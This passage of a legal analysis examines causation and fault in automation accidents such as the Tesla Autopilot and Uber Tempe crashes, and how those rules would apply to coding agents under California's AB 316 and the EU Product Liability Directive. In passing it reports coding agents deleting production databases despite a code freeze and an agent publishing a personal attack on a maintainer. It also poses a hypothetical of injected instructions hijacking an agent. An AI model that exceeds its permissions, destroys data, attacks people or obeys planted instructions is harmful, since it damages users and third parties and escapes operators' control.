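The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had also warned Tesla. After an earlier fatal crash, it recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers more effectively. It sent the recommendations to six companies, including Tesla, which did not respond. Years after McGee's crash, the road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure drivers' attention. Because that finding came later, it is better evidence that the design was dangerous than of what Tesla knew in 2019.

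Tesla had a better argument about factual cause. If a geofence had switched Autopilot off on Card Sound Road, McGee would have been driving manually, and people driving manually also reach for dropped phones. One of the victims' experts, Alan Moore, conceded that McGee could still have crashed. Another, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

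These concessions weaken the victims' case but do not defeat it. McGee could have crashed without Autopilot, but that does not mean he probably would have. He testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and a driver who believes this has less reason to look up. But he was pressing the accelerator, and the car had displayed a warning that its cruise control would not brake while he did so. Jurors could reasonably have inferred that Autopilot made him complacent, but they had to rely on his testimony and the experts' judgement because nobody could observe the same drive without Autopilot.

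Tesla's claim that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash answers only part of the case. It may be right about automatic braking, but a geofence does not need to detect a parked car in the dark, and the victims' lawyers pointed out that Cadillac already sold a system that worked only on approved roads. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, replies that such features were not standard in 2019 and that penalising their absence would discourage companies from offering any driver assistance. It also raises a serious objection to one of the three proposed changes, arguing that braking for obstacles outside the lane would cause false alarms and possibly rear-end collisions.

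The claim that Tesla failed to warn drivers adequately is harder to connect to the crash. McGee never read the electronic manual. The victims' side complained that it was hard to find, but he testified that he had not read the printed manuals for his other cars either. Tesla relies on Florida decisions holding that a poor warning cannot have caused an injury if the user did not read it. The complaint about the car's live alerts is more convincing, because a louder alarm or a longer lockout would not have depended on his reading anything. The distinction could matter on appeal, because Tesla argues that it deserves a new trial if even one of the theories the jury considered lacks support in the evidence.

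### Re-creating a crash for a jury

The judge also had to decide whether Tesla could show the jury something like a counterfactual replay. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, had driven three other 2019 cars towards stationary vehicles to see whether they would warn the driver or brake. The judge required the tests to be "substantially similar" to the crash. She excluded the tests run in daylight at 25 miles per hour, in which the cars approached the target from behind. She admitted the night-time tests, in which the cars approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 miles per hour.

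Harrington had left the other cars' driver-assistance systems switched off. Tesla said this was justified because McGee had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator, and the victims' lawyers replied that the relevant features were still working. The judge admitted the tests and left the jury to decide what state McGee's car had been in. Lawyers who offer replays of a coding agent can expect similar arguments about whether the permissions and settings match those of the original run. Under this judge's approach, small differences would affect how much weight the replay deserves, while a different task or kind of access might lead a judge to exclude it.

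### One crash in Tempe, several answers

Accident investigators divide up causes differently from juries. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and did not correctly predict her path. Vasquez was looking down for much of that time.

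The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

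The Board does not assign fault or percentages of fault. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in damages suits over the accidents they describe, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Its staff's factual findings can still be useful in court.

Prosecutors and lawyers were answering other questions about the same night.

| Question | Who answered it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What led to the crash, and what should change? | The NTSB | The operator's inattention, with failings by Uber, the pedestrian and the state |
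| Did Uber commit a crime? | A county prosecutor | No basis for criminal charges |
| Did Vasquez commit a crime? | Another prosecutor and a court | Charged with negligent homicide, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation |
| Who should compensate the family? | Uber and Herzberg's relatives | A private settlement, with no public finding of fault |

These answers are compatible. The plea did not require proof that Vasquez caused the death, because endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. A newspaper could accurately report that the operator was convicted and Uber was not, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that Uber had not contributed to the death.

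The order of the Board's list can also mislead, because "probable cause" sounds like the largest cause, although the Board did not measure how much each factor contributed. Uber had set the car's original automatic braking to be off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated the crash with that braking system active, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations. Disabling the system was therefore a likely but-for cause, though the Board did not list it separately in its formal statement.

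### How people judge humans and AI

Jurors bring their ordinary sense of causation to a case, and psychologists can test how people apply it to AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Everyone read a short story in which a person and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the person and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

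In the first study, a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. The average gap between the two ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants, an effect size just below the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large. They also blamed the AI more than the user, by 78 to 45.

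The next two studies varied who made the decisions and then swapped the roles of human and AI.

| Story | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

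The effect sizes for the first three rows were 0.52, 0.69 and 0.58. People mostly assigned causation to whoever chose the harmful method, but they held humans to a higher standard. A human who chose hacking scored 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice. When one side gave a full order and the other carried it out, the human scored higher in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI under orders has little freedom to refuse, while a human can always say no.

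The AI's extra freedom in the third story made no significant difference. Once the AI had chosen the illegal method, participants seemed not to care whether it had also chosen the goal. This matters for coding agents, which usually receive a goal from a person and choose their own methods.

Participants also departed from the but-for test. In the first study they thought there was a 38% chance of the loss without the user, but only a 16% chance without the AI. The story describes a single chain that began with the user's request, so a lawyer would probably treat both the user and the AI as necessary. People may have imagined that someone else would have made a similar request, or their judgement of blame may have influenced their estimates.

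### Adding a developer or splitting the AI

In the fourth study, the story also included the AI's developer. In one version, the developer found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer high causal ratings in both versions, with no significant difference. Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user, significantly so when the AI had chosen the method, but left the ratings for the AI largely unchanged.

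The fifth study replaced the single AI with a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, a division similar to the one between a model and its harness. When the AI side had chosen the method, the tool scored 78, the model 69 and the user 25. The user had scored 51 when the AI was a single system, despite doing the same thing in both stories.

An operator's lawyer could exploit this by describing the model, the harness and the hosting service as separate actors, while a developer's lawyer could call them all "the tool". The Shapley value had a similar weakness in the PocketOS example, where counting more conditions changed the shares. Participants could have rated everyone at 100, so they were not even dividing a fixed total. Jurors' percentages must add up to 100, so any share they assign to an extra name on the verdict form has to come from someone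 else's.

Carro and Lagnado point out that their results depend on context and come from two wealthy countries. Participants also read a few sentences that made everyone's choices plain, while jurors hear disputed evidence, receive legal instructions and argue with each other. Bank hacking is obviously wrong, and people might react differently to an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake. The earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review is mixed. In some studies of automated vehicles, people blamed the human less than the system, but in an agricultural example they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision.

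### The moral crumple zone

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) instead predicts that the nearest human takes the blame for a decision they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that blaming that person similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. But a light on their control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, when the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions, and much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

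Carro and Lagnado's results contradict a simple version of this idea. When the AI chose the harmful method, participants blamed the user less than the AI, and adding a developer to the story reduced the user's blame further. But the user in those stories had no duty to supervise, so the results are a poor test of how people blame safety drivers and plant operators. Awad and colleagues studied a closer case in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). When a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made errors, people reduced the blame they gave the machine. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards the makers of automated cars.

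The Florida jury gave the driver the larger share of blame, but this does not show that McGee was a moral crumple zone, because he had a clear view, working brakes and about 11 seconds. The punitive award of $200 million is also hard to describe as lenient towards the manufacturer. Vasquez is a better example, since she alone faced prosecution although the Board found failings throughout Uber's test programme. She had a real opportunity to prevent the crash, and watching the road was her job, but a person can deserve blame and still receive a share that belongs to someone else.

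The idea applies most directly to an engineer who is formally responsible for an agent but has little practical control over it. Amazon's phrase "user error" could describe a person who carelessly approved a deletion, or one who inherited an overly broad role from a colleague and used the tool that management wanted everyone to use. Only the second would fit Elish's description. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the engineer could see, how long they had to react and whether they could have refused to use the agent.

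### From drivers to operators

Autopilot and coding agents are most alike in the gap between what written rules forbid and what the software prevents. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to certain roads, but the car's software allowed it elsewhere. Similarly, Lemkin's code freeze forbade changes that Replit's database connection still allowed. A geofence corresponds to a setting that keeps an agent away from live systems. McGee's strikeouts resemble a log in which a user approves dozens of commands within a second of seeing them. A developer that collects such a log and changes nothing would have difficulty arguing that the next careless approval was unforeseeable.

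The comparison is weakest on supervision. A driver using Autopilot must watch the road continuously, and looking away for a few seconds is a clear breach of duty. People use coding agents so they can do something else while the agent works, and developers advertise them for this purpose. PocketOS lost its database in a single request, so nobody had 11 seconds to react. An operator is therefore more likely to be at fault for decisions made before the session, such as which credentials to supply and whether to keep a separate backup. McGee's 67% share would be a poor guide for an operator who was not watching, but a more useful one for an operator who read a dangerous command and approved it.

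The kind of harm also matters. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured, and product liability law has well-established claims for both. Coding agents have mostly caused lost data, interrupted services and lost staff time, and the economic loss rule may prevent a negligence claim for such losses from reaching a jury. Punitive damages would also be harder to win, because Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for conduct comparable to a reckless disregard for human life. This could change if an agent disabled a hospital's systems and patients were hurt.

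Tesla sold its car to McGee, an individual who could not inspect the software or negotiate its design. Many operators of coding agents are firms with engineers who can restrict access, read logs and choose another supplier, so a jury might expect more of them than of him. Lemkin, who used a product aimed at people without technical training, would have a better claim to be treated as a consumer. Benavides Leon and Angulo were neither customers nor users, had accepted no terms of service and had no chance to supervise the car, so they most resemble an outside company whose systems an agent breaks into.

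## Statutes in California and the European Union

The Miami jury divided the fault for McGee's crash under rules that apply to any defective product. Two newer laws change what the parties to an AI case may argue or must prove. California's AB 316 removes one defence. The European Union's Product Liability Directive lets courts presume that a defect caused the harm. However, companies cannot claim under the directive, and it excludes most of the losses that coding agents have caused so far.

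### One forbidden defence

AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it covers operators as well as developers. They may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still present any other affirmative defence (one that the defendant must plead and prove), including evidence about causation or foreseeability. They may also present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

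The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of chatbots. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) cites cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves. Legislators had only one well-known example of the defence, and it came from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a news report that the airline had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". But the passage of the decision in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) shows the tribunal describing what the airline's argument amounted to "in effect", so even this example may depend partly on the tribunal's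 wording. The Assembly committee thought that nobody had used the defence in California and that it would probably fail if someone did.

The industry group TechNet objected that the bill risked creating strict liability because it would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The objection was reasonable at the time because the early version contained only the prohibition. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), senators added the preserved defences on 2 September 2025. The law firm Baker Botts calls the final prohibition "narrow but targeted". A plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim.

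The prohibition stops a company from blaming an agent but still allows it to blame a person, so a developer could offer a jury an explanation like Amazon's "user error". Operators and developers may now have more reason to blame each other.

### When "unforeseeable" means "autonomous"

A developer whose agent has deleted a database will want to tell the jury that nobody could have predicted what the model did. The developer may offer this as evidence that a careful company would not have guarded against the harm, but not as a reason to treat the agent, instead of the company, as the cause.

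One way to tell which defenses AB 316 forbids is to imagine that an ordinary machine, such as a pump, had done the damage. The pump's manufacturer may argue that nobody could have known it would overheat, but it would not help to argue that the pump decided to overheat. A defendant should still be able to use the first kind of argument about an agent, but AB 316 forbids arguments that work only because the agent made a choice.

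| The defendant's argument | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the data, so the loss is not our responsibility | No | It relies only on autonomy |
| The agent's choice was a superseding cause | Probably not | It is the same argument under an older name |
| No careful firm would have expected this kind of damage | Yes | It concerns foreseeability |
| A failing disk had already destroyed the files | Yes | It concerns factual cause |
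| An attacker planted instructions that took over the agent | Yes | It blames a person |
| The developer's approval setting did not work | Yes | It concerns comparative fault |

The second row is the most likely to cause disputes, because superseding cause is normally an affirmative defence and the statute preserves any "other" affirmative defence. But according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final text, the bill prevents defendants from citing an AI's autonomous conduct as an "independent cause". That prohibition would have no effect if defendants could make the same argument under the name of superseding cause.

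According to the same analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably". That sentence seems to contradict the preserved defences, but it is probably left over from the earlier version, since the Assembly committee quoted it in May, four months before senators added those defences. The analysis's worked example also depends on foreseeability. A company releases navigation software without testing how it handles construction zones, and a car accelerates at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. The harm is foreseeable because navigation software has to cope with closures, and the pedestrian can win by proving that the testing was poor, whatever the software "decided".

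Yao describes a harder case. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of open-source software reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The operator had reportedly let the agent find bugs, respond to activity on GitHub and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. If the maintainer sued in California, the operator could not argue that the agent had acted on its own. The operator could argue that nobody would expect a bug-fixing program to attack someone's reputation, but this is weak coming from someone who let the agent answer critics in public without review.

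The operator could also deny having the state of mind that some claims require. The Assembly committee asked how claims that depend on intent, such as fraud, would work when an AI is the source of the harm, and AB 316 does not resolve the question. This defense should remain available, because denying intent is different from claiming that the agent caused the harm.

A defendant might also try to have the agent listed on the verdict form as an "entity" that shares the fault. Reading "entity" to include the agent would defeat the section's purpose, because any fault assigned to the agent could reduce what a solvent defendant owed.

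No known ruling applies section 1714.46, though the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cites it. Twelve lawsuits over psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT may also test the section. A San Francisco court coordinated them in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants could dispute whether the section covers events before 2026, such as the Replit deletion. California courts presume that new statutes govern only later conduct, but they can apply new rules for conducting trials to older disputes.

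Judges may eventually have more guidance from the American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. Its Council and members must approve a text before it becomes the Institute's position. Until they approve one on causation, judges who want the Institute's view have only the general sections on factual cause and scope of liability.

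### Defective software in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof of carelessness. Its definition of a product includes software, which according to the preamble covers AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity.

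The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which left products first sold on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. None of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 falls under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could matter for an approval system sold as a safeguard. An occasional mistake does not automatically make an agent defective, since nobody is entitled to expect perfect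 software. The release of a safer version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

The directive has no equivalent of AB 316, but a manufacturer would gain little by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. It remains liable for defects that software updates introduce while the product is under its control. The closest defence to arguing that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable is in Article 11, which excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This standard is demanding because a company's own ignorance is not enough. Member states may also remove the defence for some categories of product.

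Only natural persons can claim under the directive, apart from those who take over their claims or act on their behalf, so a company such as PocketOS could not claim for its own losses. A person can recover for death, injury, damaged property and the "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". The directive excludes property only if its owner uses it exclusively for work, so a laptop used for both work and family life qualifies. Data with any professional use do not qualify, according to the preamble, because legislators feared too many lawsuits. Most losses from coding agents involve business data, so the directive will rarely apply to them.

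Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there would have to persuade a judge to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for the delay.

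### Presuming the defect and the cause

A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 of the directive make this easier. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. A defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way. Article 10 allows several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

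| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The developer refuses to produce a session log |
| The product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | A defect | The agent lacked a security measure that the law required |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect | An agent deletes photos when asked to rename them |
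| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | An approval prompt was broken, and the agent deleted files without asking |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | The log exists, but experts cannot explain the model's behaviour |

Withholding a log directly creates only a presumption of defect. The claimant would then want the court to presume causation too, under the fourth row. But without the log, the court may not know what the defect was, and it would struggle to decide whether the damage was typical of that defect. The developer could also argue that a presumed defect is not one the claimant has "established".

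The last presumption could matter most for language models, because even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. Its value depends on each country's standard of proof. German courts ordinarily expect evidence that convinces the judge, so having to show only that a defect is likely helps claimants there. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant who has shown that a defect probably caused the loss may not need the presumption.

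Even the simplest case depends on what the user asked for. Deleting files is an obvious malfunction if the user asked the agent to rename photos, but not if the user asked it to free up disk space.

### Third parties and careless victims

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. It can be reduced or eliminated if the victim, or someone for whom the victim is responsible, was at fault.

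In the Tesla case, the driver, McGee, was a third party to the two victims, and his share of the fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by about two-thirds. Under Article 13, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims full compensation and would have to seek a contribution from the driver under national law. In California, which falls between these two systems, each defendant can owe all of a victim's financial losses but only its own share of harms such as pain and distress.

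Article 13 would also defeat many arguments about superseding causes. If an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and a defective agent obeyed them and deleted a user's photos, the developer could ask a California jury to blame the attacker. In the EU, that argument would not reduce what the developer owed the user. The developer would need another defence, such as showing that the product was not defective, that the defect made no difference or that nobody could have discovered it at the time.

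An operator's carelessness can reduce what the developer owes, depending on who suffers the loss. If a person gives an agent too much access and loses their own photos, a court may reduce the award. If a friend set up the agent, the friend's carelessness normally has no effect on what the developer owes the person who lost the photos.

### The directive that never passed

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered operators as well as developers, and companies could also have brought claims under it.

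The proposal's main presumption, in Article 4, concerned the causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. Suppose a developer skips required safety tests, its model issues a deletion command, and a company loses its records. The company can show that the developer broke a duty and that the command destroyed the records, but it may be unable to show that the missing tests led to the command. A court could have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault and that the model's output caused the loss. For systems outside the EU's "high-risk" category, which would include most coding agents, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

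The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. European companies that lose data must therefore rely on their contracts and on each country's ordinary law of fault, which the Product Liability Directive leaves in place.

### One freelancer under two laws

Suppose Lucía, a freelance translator, buys a coding agent in January 2027 and asks it to sort the folders on her laptop. The agent deletes six years of client work and 8,000 family photos. Recreating the work costs 9,000 and recovering the photos costs 1,500, in dollars or euros. She had given the agent access to the whole disk and kept no backup, so a court assigns her 30% of the fault.

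In California, both losses could count toward Lucía's damages. AB 316 would prevent the developer from arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but she would still have to prove that the developer was careless or that the product was defective. If she did, she could recover 70% of $10,500, or $7,350. The economic loss rule or the developer's terms of service, neither of which AB 316 changes, might reduce that to little or nothing.

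In an EU country that has adopted the directive, Lucía could claim the €1,500 for the photos, or €1,050 after a 30% reduction. She might also receive compensation for distress if national law allows it. Article 15 prevents the developer's terms of service from limiting this claim. To obtain the session log, she could present her original request and a list of the missing photos. But if some of the photos were also on her business website, the developer could argue that those had a professional use. The directive does not cover the client work, so she would have to seek its cost under national law, where the terms of service might still limit what she recovers.

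The EU law therefore makes it easier for Lucía to claim compensation, but for a much smaller sum. If she ran the same business through a company that owned the laptop and files, the company could not bring a claim under the directive.

### When only the developer holds the logs

Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure do. With a hosted coding agent, the developer may hold the session log, the hidden instructions and the only copy of the model that investigators could replay. If claimants lose whenever that evidence is missing, the developer has a reason to keep as little of it as possible. A presumption against the developer reverses this incentive, because an innocent developer can use the log to clear itself.

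American courts have shifted the burden of proof for similar reasons. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required when there was no lifeguard. Nobody saw the accident. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A claimant could make the same argument against a developer that carelessly failed to record what its agent did.

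The main objection to a presumption is that it makes some defendants pay for harm they did not cause. How often this happens depends on how common defects are and how often developers can use logs to clear themselves. In an invented example, defects caused 60 of 100 disputed deletions and users' own instructions caused the other 40. If claimants bear the burden of proof and the evidence is missing, all 100 lose, 60 of them wrongly. If the law instead presumes a defect and developers can clear themselves in 30 of the 40 cases caused by users, only 10 results are wrong. But if defects caused only 20 of the deletions and developers could clear themselves in just 10 of the other 80, the presumption would produce 70 wrong results instead of 20. This is a good reason for Article 10 to require claimants to show that a defect or causal link is likely before difficulty of proof can help them.

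Developers also do not control all the evidence. PocketOS and Railway, for example, each held some of it. A log can record which command the agent ran but not why, so it may not help an innocent developer much. Keeping complete logs also means storing customers' code, passwords and personal information for longer.

Article 9 avoids some of these problems because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer would not lose for failing to produce PocketOS's settings. But a developer that never kept a session log may have nothing to disclose, and so may escape the presumption it would face if it had kept the log and refused to produce it. The preamble requires defendants to compile evidence they already have into new documents, but probably not to run a replay. Yao would instead include logging in the developer's duty of care, so that failing to keep a usable record would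 itself be evidence of fault.
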